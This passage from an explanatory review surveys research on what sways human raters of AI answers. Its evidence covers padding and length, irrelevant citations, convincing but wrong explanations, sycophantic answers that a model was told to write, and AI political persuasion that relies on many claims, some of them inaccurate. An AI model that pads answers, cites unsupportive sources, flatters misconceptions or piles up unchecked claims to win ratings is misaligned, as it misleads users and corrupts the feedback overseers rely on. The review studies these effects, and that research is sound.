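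The researchers measured the strength of their evidence with Bayes factors. A Bayes factor of 10 means that the data are ten times as likely if there is an effect as if there is none, and they counted anything above 10 as strong evidence. These were the main comparisons:

- People were more confident in "somewhat sure" than in "not sure", and more confident again in "sure", with Bayes factors above 100 for every model.
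- People were more confident after a short explanation than after none, with a Bayes factor above 100.
- People were more confident after a long explanation than after a short one, with a Bayes factor of 25.

Bayes factors measure how certain an effect is, not how large it is. How well people told right answers from wrong ones is a more useful measure of the harm done by length. Steyvers and colleagues measured how often participants gave a randomly chosen right answer a higher probability of being correct than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing would score 0.50. Participants scored 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with none. The Bayes factor for this difference was 0.23, moderate evidence that length did not affect how well they told right answers from wrong ones. Longer explanations made people more confident in right and wrong answers alike.

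Comparing a short explanation with none does not isolate the effect of length, because the short explanation also adds a reason, which a reader might sensibly give some credit. Comparing long explanations with short ones comes closer, though the long ones also contained more detail. In both comparisons, if the added material had been good evidence, people should have become better at spotting wrong answers, but they did not.

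The models' explanations conveyed less about which answers were right than the probabilities the models assigned internally to those answers. The probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones with scores of 0.75 to 0.78, while people who read the ordinary explanations scored only 0.59 to 0.60. When the researchers kept only the ratings in which the stated confidence matched the model's internal confidence, people's scores improved. This is the situation in the first half of the Bayesian example, where tone tracks accuracy and readers benefit from following it.

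Steyvers and colleagues offer two possible reasons why ordinary explanations sound more confident than the model is. The first is RLHF, since people tend to prefer longer and more detailed explanations. The second is that once a model has given an answer, it continues with the text most likely to follow, which usually defends that answer. This second reason doesn't involve raters, so if it is correct, changing the raters would fix only part of the problem.

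### Useless padding in peer reviews

The cleanest evidence on length comes from scientists who rated one another's work. Goldberg, Stelmakh and colleagues (2023), in *Peer Reviews of Peer Reviews*, ran a randomised trial at NeurIPS 2022, a leading machine learning conference. They chose ten reviews of submitted papers and made a longer version of each with no new information. They repeated the summary in other sections, turned headings into introductory sentences, wrote out the multiple-choice ratings in words and copied in the submitted paper's abstract. The average length rose from 268 words to 755.

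The raters were 458 people who had served at the conference, 334 as reviewers and 124 as meta-reviewers, who oversee the reviewing of several papers. Each received one paper and either the original review or the padded version, chosen at random, and scored the review from 1 to 7. The original reviews averaged 3.73 and the padded ones 4.29. A randomly chosen rater of the padded version gave a higher score than a randomly chosen rater of the original 64% of the time, counting ties as half (95% interval 60% to 69%).

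Raters also scored four specific qualities on a five-point scale. Padding raised the score for coverage most, by 0.83 points, although the padded reviews covered nothing new. It raised constructiveness by 0.37 points, substantiation by 0.31 and understanding of the paper by 0.25. Asking about separate criteria therefore did not stop padding from raising scores. Padding raised the overall score by 0.58 points among reviewers and 0.39 among meta-reviewers, but with only 124 meta-reviewers the difference may be due to chance.

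Few studies isolate generic persuasiveness this well. The researchers added only repetition, so the higher score could not reflect better content. Random assignment rules out the possibility that kinder raters happened to read longer reviews. The raters were also fully detached from the papers. They had not written them, so flattery could not explain the result, and they had not handled them at the conference, so they had never seen the original reviews. Ignorance of the field could not explain the result either, since the researchers had matched raters to papers in their area.

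In the same study, Goldberg and colleagues also asked authors to rate the reviews of their own papers. They compared 418 pairs of ratings in which one author had rated a favourable and an unfavourable review of the same paper. The two reviews were similar in length, and people other than the authors had rated them about equally good. Authors rated the favourable review 1.4 points higher on average, while raters who were not authors showed no strong preference for favourable reviews. Using raters who are not the recipients thus seems to remove most of the advantage of good news, but people with no connection to the paper still rated padded reviews more than half a point higher.

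In the experiment by Cheng and colleagues, people rated an AI 0.46 points higher, also on a seven-point scale, when it affirmed their behaviour in their own real conflicts. The settings differ too much for a precise comparison, but the effect of padding on detached raters is clearly not trivial next to the effect of flattery on the people being flattered.

The trial's results may not carry over to AI answers. People wrote the reviews, and the padding nearly tripled their length, which is more than most answers could gain without looking strange. The raters were volunteers who knew they were in a study and faced no consequences, so they may have read less carefully than they would for a real decision. Each rater also saw only one version, and would surely have noticed the repetition with both side by side. But padding is harder to recognise when comparing answers from two AI models, because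 the answers also differ in wording and content.

### Length in professional work

Lawyers appear to rely on length too, even when comparing two pieces of work directly. In *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked 51 practising lawyers to judge legal work written by Claude Opus 4.6. The tasks came from an existing collection, so the lawyers were not the clients. The researchers had instructed the model to write excellent, good or intermediate versions. In pairwise comparisons, the lawyers chose the version meant to be better 66.9% of the time, typically in about two minutes.

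The better versions were usually longer. To separate length from quality, Yang and colleagues had the model rewrite the weaker version of each pair so that the longer version became the shorter one, and lawyers who had taken part earlier judged 300 such pairs. About 66% of the original preference above chance was associated with length. This estimate assumes that being longer helps the better version as much as being shorter hurts it. They also warn against calling all of it bias, because careful legal work often needs more words to deal with exceptions. The rewritten versions may have gained substance along with the extra words, which could not have happened in the peer-review trial.

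In medicine, *Preferred, Not Safer* (2026) examined answers to written clinical cases. The preferred answers were systematically longer than the rejected ones, even when they were no better on the criteria most important for safety. Preference was negatively correlated with performance on those criteria, for shorter and longer cases alike. These correlations do not show that length caused the preference, but they count against the idea that raters choose longer clinical answers because the extra text makes them safer.

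### How much length is worth on public platforms

Public platforms collect far more votes than any of these experiments, but with much less control. Their analysts add a term for the difference in length between the two answers to the rule that turns votes into model ratings. The term's coefficient shows how strongly length is associated with winning after accounting for the strength of the two models. The unit is normally one standard deviation, a fairly typical difference in length between two answers on that platform. When two models are equally strong and their answers match in other measured features, the coefficient replaces the lead in points in the formula that reward models use. With a coefficient of 0.25, an answer that is one unit longer wins with probability 1 / (1 + e^(−0.25)), or about 56%.

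*Search Arena* (Miroyan, Wu et al., 2025) estimated the coefficient for models that search the web. *SciArena* (Zhao, Zhang et al., 2025) estimated it for answers to questions about scientific literature and compared the result with the figure for Chatbot Arena.

| Platform | Length coefficient | Longer answer wins |
|---|---|---|
| Search Arena | 0.33 | 58% |
| Chatbot Arena | 0.25 | 56% |
| SciArena | 0.14 | 54% |

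These advantages are small in a single vote, but they can change a ranking. On the scale leaderboards commonly use, a 400-point lead means tenfold odds of winning, and SciArena's coefficient equals about 24 points. In January 2026, 25 points separated the first and second models on its leaderboard. Chatbot Arena's coefficient equals about 43 points and Search Arena's about 58. On Chatbot Arena, an answer two standard deviations longer than the other would win about 62% of the time.

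Zhao and colleagues take their low coefficient as a sign that SciArena has less length bias. Its voters are researchers, who might be harder to impress. But the platform also removes formatting and gives both models the same retrieved texts, so the answers may differ less in length. One standard deviation would then be fewer words, and the coefficient could be smaller even if each extra word had just as much influence.

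Many of these voters rate answers to their own questions, which Miroyan and colleagues regard as an advantage because only the user knows the intention behind the question. The coefficients therefore do not directly measure the preferences of detached raters. However, outsiders tend to make similar choices. Experts agreed with 68% of the votes in a sample of 100 from Search Arena, leaving out ties, and a second researcher in a related field agreed with 82% of a larger sample from SciArena. Length is also a generic feature of an answer, and the peer-review trial shows that it can sway people who have no use for the text. The effect on detached raters could still be smaller or larger, since a user has to read the whole answer and may resent its length, while a rater who skims it has less reason to.

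Some of the association with length must also exist because longer answers are sometimes better. On Search Arena, the length coefficient fell to 0.16 for simple factual questions, where extra text adds little. Users may have wanted short answers to these questions, or they may have found factual answers easier to check and so relied less on length as a clue to quality.

A more recent analysis also shows how hard it is to isolate length. Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026), in *What Wins a Vote?*, studied about 137,000 votes on Compar:IA, a French government platform where users also judge answers to their own prompts. After controlling for formatting, each standard deviation of additional length was associated with 8.3% higher odds of winning, which is a win probability of only 52%. This figure is not comparable with those in the table because the study scales length differences in another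 way. The estimate shrank further when they added measures of vocabulary. Longer answers also tend to have more bold text, lists and headings, so the votes cannot fully separate the effect of length from that of formatting. Citations have a similar association with votes on some platforms.

Leaderboards can correct statistically for features such as length and formatting, and according to *RSI Arena*, the successor to Chatbot Arena's leaderboard has done so by default since May 2025. When Zilinskas and colleagues corrected Compar:IA's ranking for formatting, length and language together, 36 of the 116 models moved by at least ten places, but the corrected ranking agreed no better with outside tests of ability. If length and formatting only inflated ratings, removing their influence should have brought the ranking closer to those tests, unless the tests measure something quite different from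 what users want. The correction may also remove some real quality, since it cannot distinguish a thorough long answer from a repetitive one.

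## Citations and convincing wrong reasoning

Citations and step-by-step arguments give a rater something specific to verify, which a confident tone or length does not. The rater could open the source or go through the steps. This is a large part of why citations and arguments persuade people, since readers reasonably assume that a writer who makes checking easy expects the claims to hold up.

Among people, this assumption works because someone occasionally checks. A scientist who cites a paper that doesn't support a claim risks a complaint from the paper's author, so readers can trust most citations without opening them. The only penalty a model faces in training is a lower score. If raters never open the sources, an irrelevant citation scores as well as a relevant one, and a false step in an argument doesn't lower the score as long as it reads well.

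### Voters who reward irrelevant citations

On Search Arena, which is open to the public, answers with more citations tend to win. Miroyan and colleagues estimated a coefficient of 0.21 for the number of citations, so an answer that is one unit higher on that measure than its rival has about a 55% chance of winning. As with length, these votes come from the people who received the answers.

The researchers examined about 800 conversations to find out whether voters cared if the sources supported the claims. A language model split each answer into separate claims and labelled the web page cited for each claim as supporting it, irrelevant to it or contradicting it. The coefficient was 0.29 for supporting citations and 0.27 for irrelevant ones, each corresponding to a win probability of about 57%. Contradicting citations had no significant effect.

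Among the irrelevant citations, Miroyan and colleagues found sources that were only loosely related to the claim, claims that went slightly beyond what the source stated, and connections the model had made up. A voter would have to read the cited page closely to notice any of this.

Voters seemed to respond to a citation's source. Responses that cited technology sites, community blogs or social media won slightly more often, and those that cited Wikipedia won slightly less often. Miroyan and colleagues suggest that Wikipedia articles are often too broad for the question, or too old for one about current events. A voter can usually tell that a link leads to Wikipedia without opening it, so voters could have shown this preference while checking very little.

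These figures are correlations, and they can be partly explained without assuming that voters were misled. Answers with many cited claims are usually long, and long answers win more often on this platform anyway. Some voters may also value a loosely related page as further reading. But if voters had regularly checked whether the cited pages supported the claims, the two coefficients should have been further apart.

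### Researchers judging scientific answers

The results are quite different on SciArena, where the voters are researchers. Zhao and colleagues found that the number of citations had a coefficient of only 0.04. The coefficient was 0.155 for citations that supported the claim and −0.154 for those that did not. An answer with one more unit of unsupportive citations would win about 46% of the time.

The comparison with Search Arena is not exact, because Zhao and colleagues put irrelevant and contradicting citations in one category. The combined figure could be negative even if researchers didn't mind irrelevant citations, as long as they strongly disliked contradicting ones. Even so, some of the researchers must have noticed when a citation did not fit, or noticed something else wrong with the answers containing such citations.

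Hou, Daumé and colleagues (2026), in *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data*, analysed 12,249 of SciArena's comparisons again and separated the number of citations from their variety. They measured variety with a formula from information theory:

variety = −Σ p log₂ p

Here p is the share of an answer's citations that go to one source, and the sum runs over all its sources. An answer that cites one paper four times scores 0, while an answer that cites four papers once each scores 2.

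An increase of one standard deviation in variety raised the probability of winning by 1.8 percentage points, while the same increase in the number of citations lowered it by 3.5 points. Hou and colleagues held several other features fixed, including length and how much content was unique to each answer. When variety is also fixed, an additional citation will often repeat a source the answer has already used, which adds clutter but no evidence. This may be why having more citations seemed harmless in the first analysis but seemed to lower the chance of winning in the second, although both used SciArena's votes.

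They also examined 169 comparisons from ResearchQA, a dataset whose questions come from published survey articles, so the 31 PhD-level annotators had not asked the questions themselves. The annotators too preferred more variety (by 11.7 points) and fewer citations (by 6.5 points). They penalised answers whose in-text citations did not match the reference list, by 10.1 points per standard deviation. Their preference for longer answers was stronger than any of these, at 21.4 points.

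Annotators in both datasets could open the cited sources, but the analysis doesn't show that they did. A reader can see how varied the citations are, and whether they match the reference list, without leaving the page. Citing four different papers looks better than citing one paper four times, even if none of them supports the claim. Of these analyses, only the one by Zhao and colleagues tested whether researchers' votes depended on what the sources contained.

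### Why researchers and the public may differ

| | Search Arena | SciArena | ResearchQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raters | General public | Researchers | PhD-level annotators |
| Had asked the question | Yes | Yes | No |
| More citations | Preferred | Little effect, or disliked with variety and length fixed | Disliked with variety and length fixed |
| Citations that do not support the claim | Irrelevant ones preferred | Disliked | Not measured |

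Voters on both Search Arena and SciArena had asked the questions themselves, so this cannot explain the gap between the two platforms. Access to the sources is not enough to explain it either, because Search Arena's answers cited web pages that its voters could have looked up.

Expertise is the most likely explanation, and it may matter mainly because it makes citations quicker to check. A researcher who sees an author's name and a year may already know the paper and realise within seconds that it is about something else. A member of the public would have to open an unfamiliar page and work out what it shows.

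The platforms also differ in other ways; for example, SciArena's answers are more uniform. The obvious test would be to show both groups the same cited answers, but nobody has done this. AI judges should be considered separately, because Hou and colleagues found that they weigh citations differently from people.

None of the three datasets covers a rater who lacks expertise and also did not ask the question. Many contractors who rate answers for AI companies are in this position. The closest evidence comes from experiments in which crowdworkers judged facts that researchers had chosen.

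### Explanations that help until they are wrong

*Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (Si, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) reports an early experiment of this kind. In it, 80 crowdworkers each judged whether 20 claims were true or false, and half of the claims were true. The claims came from a game in which people use Wikipedia to write statements meant to fool other players, so they were hard to judge from memory.

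Some participants saw only the claim. Others also saw either ten Wikipedia paragraphs or a short explanation by ChatGPT that included its verdict. The model was GPT-3.5, which is now several generations old, and its verdict was right for 78% of the claims. One group saw both the paragraphs and the explanation, with citations linking the two. Another saw two explanations, one for the claim and one against it.

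The table shows the share of claims that each group judged correctly, split by whether the verdict in ChatGPT's single explanation was right or wrong.

| Shown with the claim | ChatGPT right | ChatGPT wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 61% | 49% |
| Wikipedia paragraphs | 79% | 54% |
| Explanation | 87% | 35% |
| Paragraphs and explanation | 87% | 43% |
| Explanations for both sides | 73% | 56% |

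When ChatGPT was wrong, people who read its explanation did worse than people who had no help. They accepted its wrong verdict 65% of the time. They also spent about as long on the wrong explanations as on the right ones, so they do not seem to have become suspicious and slowed down. Many wrote that the explanation looked convincing, particularly when it quoted from the Wikipedia paragraphs, or that they knew nothing about the topic and trusted it.

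Seeing the evidence did not fully protect people from a wrong explanation. On claims that ChatGPT explained wrongly, people who saw only the paragraphs were right 54% of the time, while those who also saw the explanation were right 43% of the time. With 16 people in each group, this difference could be due to chance. Seeing arguments for both sides did protect people, but it made them less accurate when ChatGPT's single explanation would have been right. Participants mostly chose the side with the better argument, and ChatGPT could argue well for a false claim by inventing a detail. For example, it supported a claim that Joe Torre ranked third among baseball managers for wins, although he ranked fifth.

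The averages over all the claims don't show any of this. People judged 74% of claims correctly with explanations and 73% with paragraphs, and explanations took 1.01 minutes per claim instead of 2.53, so someone who looked only at these averages would choose the explanations.

Better models make the average look more favourable still. Suppose that a model's verdict is right with probability p and that people respond to right and wrong explanations as they did in this experiment. Explanations then beat paragraphs when

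0.87p + 0.35(1 − p) > 0.79p + 0.54(1 − p)

This is true whenever p is above about 70%. For a model that is right 95% of the time, people would judge about 84% of claims correctly with explanations and 78% with paragraphs. They would still accept nearly two-thirds of the model's mistakes. The calculation assumes those mistakes are no harder to notice than GPT-3.5's, which is probably optimistic.

### Sources and explanations compared

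A later and larger experiment separated the effect of an explanation from that of a list of sources. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, gave 308 people eight factual questions, each with two possible answers, that most people had got wrong in an earlier test. Participants saw an answer from an invented AI system called Theta, which was right half the time, and then gave their own. Theta's answer came with an explanation, three links to sources, both or neither.

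The researchers had chosen the questions and paid everyone the same, so the participants had little stake in the answers. Their main task was to answer the questions, but they also used a seven-point scale to rate how well Theta justified its answer. This second task is close to what raters of AI answers do.

| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted (false positive rate) | Justification rating, right answers | Justification rating, wrong answers |
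|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 67.2% | 78.2% | 2.58 | 2.81 |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 5.52 | 5.51 |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 4.45 | 3.90 |
| Both | 79.9% | 76.9% | 5.99 | 5.44 |

Answers with an explanation scored much higher for justification than answers without one, but explanations of right answers scored 5.52 and explanations of wrong answers scored 5.51. A developer who used these ratings to choose between answers could tell whether an answer had an explanation, but not whether the explanation was true.

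Sources worked better than explanations. They raised acceptance of right answers and lowered acceptance of wrong ones by 10 points, and they affected the justification rating less when the answer was wrong. Overall, participants were correct 52.6% of the time with only sources, 51.5% with both sources and an explanation, and 47.7% with only an explanation. These percentages are low because the questions were difficult and Theta was often wrong.

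However, this was a favourable test for sources. The links were real and relevant, and mostly led to accurate information, so anyone who opened one beside a wrong answer had a good chance of finding the correction. A model would score higher by citing pages that did not contradict its answer. Kim and colleagues warn that fake or irrelevant sources might make people trust an answer more without helping them check it, which fits the pattern on Search Arena.

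Most participants (189 of 308) never opened a source, and 45 opened at least one in all four tasks that offered them. When Theta was wrong, those who clicked on a source gave the correct answer more often than those who did not (37.0% against 24.2%), but they still accepted 63% of the wrong answers.

Sources made people less likely to accept a wrong answer, but also more confident in their own final answer. When Theta was wrong, people's average confidence was 4.92 out of 7 with neither sources nor an explanation, and 5.43 with sources alone. Some participants wrote that an answer seemed more credible simply because it had sources.

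### Contradictions, and gaps that readers fill

Some errors are visible in the text. One of Theta's wrong answers stated that more than two-thirds of South America's population live in Brazil, but gave Brazil's population as about 213 million and the continent's as about 430 million, which makes the share about half. Three of the twelve wrong explanations contradicted themselves like this. Participants accepted 69.7% of the answers with contradictory explanations and 83.3% of those with consistent ones.

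The contradictions clearly made some readers suspicious, though most still accepted the answer. Kim and colleagues had not planted the contradictions, so the three questions may also have differed from the others in other ways. But Si and colleagues similarly found that when people correctly rejected ChatGPT's explanation without having the Wikipedia paragraphs, the most common reason was that it contradicted itself (41% of cases). Relying on contradictions to spot wrong answers is worrying, because a more capable model can reach the same wrong conclusion without contradicting itself.

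Readers may miss problems in an answer because they mentally repair them while reading. In *Plausibility as Failure*, Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues (2025) studied how three evaluators judged answers from four chatbots over three rounds. The evaluators were on the research team, but other members had written the questions, and the evaluators did not know which chatbot had produced each answer. When an answer was fluent and well organised, they tended to fill in missing steps and reconcile contradictions. They also treated speculation as reasonable elaboration.

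Such a reader supplies the missing link and then gives the answer credit for it. In the coffee plan, for example, a reader might see a report on software subscriptions and think that customers probably behave much the same with any subscription. That may be a sensible guess, but the reader made it, and the answer gave no evidence for it.

The evaluators in this study also gave credit for the number of references, even when some were irrelevant or did not open. They did so inconsistently, and sometimes marked down answers with sound sources. They often mixed up the separate criteria on their forms, for example by judging correctness by an answer's depth. One evaluator gave an answer about train travel the lowest score for relevance, another gave it a middling score and the third gave it the highest.

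In the last round, the researchers asked about things that did not exist, including a UNESCO charter on AI education. Le Chat described the charter's adoption and its main changes. Gemini replied that there was no such charter, but then listed changes that UNESCO had made in the field. None of the evaluators reported this list as a problem, although the form for this round asked them to look for errors. Oliveira and colleagues regard the list as misleading speculation. Some readers might find it useful, since Gemini had already corrected the question.

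The study had only three evaluators, so it can show how people repair an answer but not how often they do. They were also researchers who work on generative AI and knew the purpose of the experiment. Knowing that AI answers can be wrong was evidently not enough to make them check every claim.

### Convincing answers to misconceptions

The experiments so far mostly used wrong explanations of ordinary quality. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) tested answers they had deliberately made persuasive. They collected 266 common misconceptions and wrote prompts in which a user stated one and asked for a comment. One of the hardest misconceptions was that the sun is yellow when viewed from space.

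To produce the wrong answers, the researchers instructed an early version of Claude to agree with the user's mistake. They generated 4,096 answers to each prompt and kept the one a reward model scored highest. According to one answer, the sun appears white in NASA's photographs only because the cameras have special filters. This sounds like inside knowledge, and a reader cannot disprove it from the text. Because the model had in effect been told to deceive, the experiment shows how well deception can work but not how often a chatbot would attempt it unprompted.

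Five crowdworkers compared each of these answers with a truthful answer that explained the mistake. They were not the users who held the misconception, and the researchers did not allow them to use the internet or other fact-checking tools. The crowdworkers usually preferred the truthful answer, but less reliably for the harder misconceptions.

This is one of the clearest tests of what remains when someone other than the user does the rating. The crowdworkers got no personal pleasure from an answer that agreed with the user, so if they chose a wrong answer, its argument had probably persuaded them. However, many people believe that the sun is yellow, and an answer that agreed with the user about this would also have agreed with any crowdworker who shared the belief.

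The contest also favoured the wrong answers, which had gone through a selection that the truthful ones had not. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that some of the "misconceptions" may be true, in which case the crowdworkers who chose the agreeing answer were right. On the other hand, current models can write more persuasively than a model from 2023.

The truthful answers did well partly because they gave reasons. The researchers also tested short corrections such as "Actually, that doesn't seem right to me", this time using the reward model from Claude 2's training as the judge. It rated the persuasive wrong answer, which can also give reasons, above the short correction for 95% of the misconceptions. It usually rated truthful answers with explanations above the wrong ones, but for the hardest misconceptions it still rated the wrong answer higher 45% of the time.

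### What it costs to find one false step

Suppose that a chatbot defends the coffee plan as follows:

1. Each subscriber brings in £4 a month.
2. Subscribers stay for 24 months on average, according to a survey of subscription businesses.
3. Each subscriber therefore brings in 24 × £4 = £96.
4. Winning a subscriber costs £40, so each one leaves £56 and the plan is sound.

A rater can compare the first step with the question and check the sums in the last two in a few seconds, and all three are fine. To find the error in step 2, the rater has to open the survey and notice that it covered software companies. The rater then needs the figure for coffee, which is six months and turns the £56 gain on each subscriber into a £16 loss.

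The three correct steps make the false one harder to suspect. A rater who has just confirmed the arithmetic may feel they have checked the whole argument, when they have checked only the parts that were easy to check. Kim and colleagues saw something similar when they watched people use ChatGPT. One question was how many grains of rice would lie on the last square of a Go board if the number doubled on every square. ChatGPT based its calculation on the wrong board size. One participant accepted the answer at first and found the mistake only after looking at the sources.

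In their main experiment, participants spent 2.11 minutes on a task when they opened a source and 1.08 minutes when they did not. Checking a source for the coffee plan would probably add more than that extra minute, because the experiment's questions had yes-or-no answers or something close, and the linked pages were relevant. The coffee rater would have to find out whom a survey covered and then search for a better one. If training had taught the model to fabricate evidence, the rater might have to search for a survey that did not exist.

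A rater also does not know in advance which answers are wrong, so the extra minute has to go on every answer. The cost of catching one more mistake is therefore

extra minutes per answer / (share of answers that are wrong × increase in the share of mistakes caught)

In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, half the answers were wrong, and people who opened a source caught 12.8 percentage points more of the mistakes. This works out to 1.03 / (0.5 × 0.128), or about 16 minutes for each additional mistake caught. If only one answer in ten were wrong, the same checking would take about 80 minutes per mistake. These figures are rough because participants chose whether to click, and those who did may already have been more careful.

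The person selling coffee would gladly spend 80 minutes on the check to avoid losing £16 on every customer, but a rater who earns a fixed amount per answer would get no extra pay for that time.

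## How much of AI persuasion depends on knowing the person

A convincing answer may owe some of its effect to what the model knows about its reader. Ratings of AI answers rarely show how much, because few studies control what the model knows about the person judging it. Experiments on political persuasion do control this. Researchers give a model personal data about some participants, chosen at random, and withhold it for the rest. They then compare how far the opinions of each group move. The movement without personal data is roughly the generic part of persuasion, and any extra movement with the data is the personal part:

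personal part = opinion change with personal data − opinion change without it

In the coffee example, this would be the difference between defending the subscription plan to anyone and defending it to a particular person, with the information that they are 50, cautious and worried about savings.

### Three ways to use personal data

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest experiments of this kind. In three experiments with 76,977 UK adults, 19 models argued for 707 political positions. Conversations averaged seven turns and nine minutes. Participants rated their agreement with the position from 0 to 100 before and after. The persuasive effect is the difference in final agreement between these participants and a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

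The researchers gave models personal data in three ways:

- They added the participant's starting opinion, and the participant's own explanation of it, to the model's instructions.
- They trained models further on successful persuasive conversations, about half of which came with personal data. As well as opinions and explanations, the data covered nine items such as age, gender, ideology and party.
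- They trained a reward model to predict which reply would change a person's mind most. The chatbot wrote at least 12 possible replies at each turn, and the reward model chose one, either with or without the personal data.

Across all three methods, personal data added 0.43 percentage points to the persuasive effect (95% interval 0.22 to 0.64). The effect without personal data was 8.5 points, so knowing the person made the models about 5% more persuasive. Hackenburg and colleagues' 11 separate estimates for different methods and types of model range from −0.20 to 0.94 points, and the interval for the highest extends to 1.81.

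Personal data can help only if people differ in what persuades them. Suppose argument A moves younger people by 10 points and older people by 6, while argument B does the reverse. Without age data, a model moves people by 8 points on average with either argument. With age data, it can use the more effective argument for each person and move everyone by 10. But if A moves both groups by 9 points and B moves both by 7, A works better for everyone, and age data adds nothing. Hackenburg and colleagues take the small effect they found as support for theories that people respond to messages in much the same way. It could also mean that the models made poor use of the data.

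The 8.5 points are not purely generic, because a model can learn about people by talking with them and, unlike a fixed message, adapt to what they say. When participants read a 200-word message by GPT-4o instead of talking with it, their opinions moved by 6.1 points, about two-thirds of the effect of a conversation. The proportion was about the same for GPT-4.5. The remaining third may come from answering people's particular objections or from telling them more. Reading a fixed message is closer than a conversation to what a rater does when scoring a finished answer.

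### Other methods, and the role of claims

The same experiments tested several other ways to make a model more persuasive. In the table, "commercial models" are those that companies had already trained extensively for conversation, and the reward model's row excludes any gain from personal data.

| Change | Gain (points) | Effect before the change (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Personal data, all methods | 0.43 | 8.5 |
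| Instructions to use facts and evidence | 2.29 | 8.3 |
| Reward model, open-source models | 2.32 | 7.3 |
| Reward model, commercial models | 0.63 | 9.8 |
| Newer version of GPT-4o | 3.50 | 8.6 |
| Ten times the computing power in initial training (predicted) | 1.59 | 10.6 |

Most of these gains are several times larger than the gain from personal data. The exception is the reward model's effect on commercial models, where the intervals overlap. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that these models' replies were so similar that the reward model had little variation to select from. The two versions of GPT-4o, from August 2024 and March 2025, were about the same size, so the researchers attribute the gap between them to the later stages of training.

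Strategies built around the listener were less persuasive than a basic instruction to be as persuasive as possible. "Deep canvassing", in which the model first draws out a person's views, did 1.5 points worse, and "moral reframing", which connects a position to the person's values, did 0.8 points worse. The model was most persuasive when instructed to supply plenty of facts and evidence.

A model made many more claims when it followed these instructions. The newer GPT-4o, for example, made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation, compared with fewer than 10 under other instructions. Across the eight sets of instructions, each additional claim was associated with about 0.30 points more persuasion. The number of claims accounted for an estimated 44% of the variation in persuasive effect across all conditions, and 75% among commercial models. The researchers randomised the instructions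 rather than the number of claims, so other changes in the text could explain part of this relationship.

Accuracy tended to fall as persuasion rose. A model with web search rated 81% of claims as accurate, and its ratings agreed closely with those of professional fact-checkers. When the newer GPT-4o was told to use facts and evidence, only 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. Its share of accurate claims was also about 12.5 percentage points lower than the older version's. Choosing replies with the reward model lowered the share for open-source models by 2.2 points.

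False claims did not seem to persuade better than true ones. In one test, telling Llama 3.1 405B to use made-up information raised its share of inaccurate claims by 2.5 percentage points but made it no more persuasive. The errors therefore look more like a by-product of making many claims than the reason the claims worked. But if raters don't check answers, a false claim can still raise a score by being as convincing as a true one.

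### AI against expert persuaders

The number of claims also helps explain why AI can beat skilled people. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) report four experiments in which 6,923 people had 18,978 conversations without knowing whether they were talking to a person or an AI. The first three experiments covered ten UK policy positions and measured opinions from 0 to 100, as in the earlier work. The control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

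The strongest human opponents were 56 debaters who had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. They chose the policy positions, spent about eight paid hours researching them and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. In the second experiment, 43 of them returned after coaching. They practised against the AI and saw how much each of their earlier conversations had changed the other person's opinion. They could also see what the AI would have written at any point in those conversations.

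| Human persuaders | Their effect (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Randomly recruited members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The AI's 4.6-point lead over the elite debaters is based on AI results from several experiments. In the first experiment alone, the lead was 6.0 points, which is the fairer figure to compare with the 4.1-point lead after coaching. Coaching therefore seems to have narrowed the gap, but the debaters improved by only about one point, which could be due to chance.

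The AI's replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters' replies before coaching averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds. In the second experiment, the researchers therefore also tested an AI with limits on length and speed, whose replies averaged 55 words and took 92 seconds. With these limits, the AI's lead over the coached debaters fell from 4.1 points to 0.0 (95% interval −1.7 to 1.6), and its claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12.

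The limits changed length and speed together, so the experiment cannot show how much each contributed. Hackenburg and colleagues note that long, rapid messages may also give people less chance to think of objections. But when they adjusted for the number of claims, they found no significant difference in persuasiveness between AI and humans.

Participants also rated their conversation partners, which is closer to what raters of AI answers do. With the limits in place, the AI's scores for argument strength and for how much people felt they had learned each fell by about 12 points out of 100, while scores for feeling understood and for enjoyment fell by 6 to 7 points. Giving people less information therefore lowered their opinion of the AI's arguments more than their opinion of its manner.

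People did not seem to discount false claims. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of claims explained 89% of the variation in average persuasive effect, while the number of accurate claims explained 75%. If people had ignored the false claims, the number of accurate claims should have predicted the effect better. The share of a persuader's claims that were false barely correlated (0.05) with people's sense that the persuader had lied or made things up. People's feeling that they had learned a lot was also associated as strongly with false claims as with true ones.

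The number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of words did. This differs from the effect of padded text on ratings, because padding adds words but no claims.

### Why many claims might replace personal knowledge

Hackenburg and colleagues offer three possible reasons why making more claims is more persuasive, but they cannot distinguish between them with their data. Each claim may add a little to the effect. People may treat a large number of arguments as a sign of a strong case. Or a longer list may be more likely to include the argument that a particular person finds convincing.

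If the last explanation is right, it could account for the small effect of personal data. Suppose each reader will respond to only one of 20 arguments, and the persuader doesn't know which. A persuader with room for two arguments will reach 10% of readers, and would gain a lot from knowing which argument each reader responds to. If there is room for all 20, the persuader will reach everyone, and knowing the readers would add nothing.

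The same reasoning applies to raters, although real arguments are less clear-cut and no reader absorbs everything in a long text. An answer that gives six different reasons to believe in the coffee plan does not need to suit one particular rater, because raters with different backgrounds can each find one they like.

### Studies that found more from personal data

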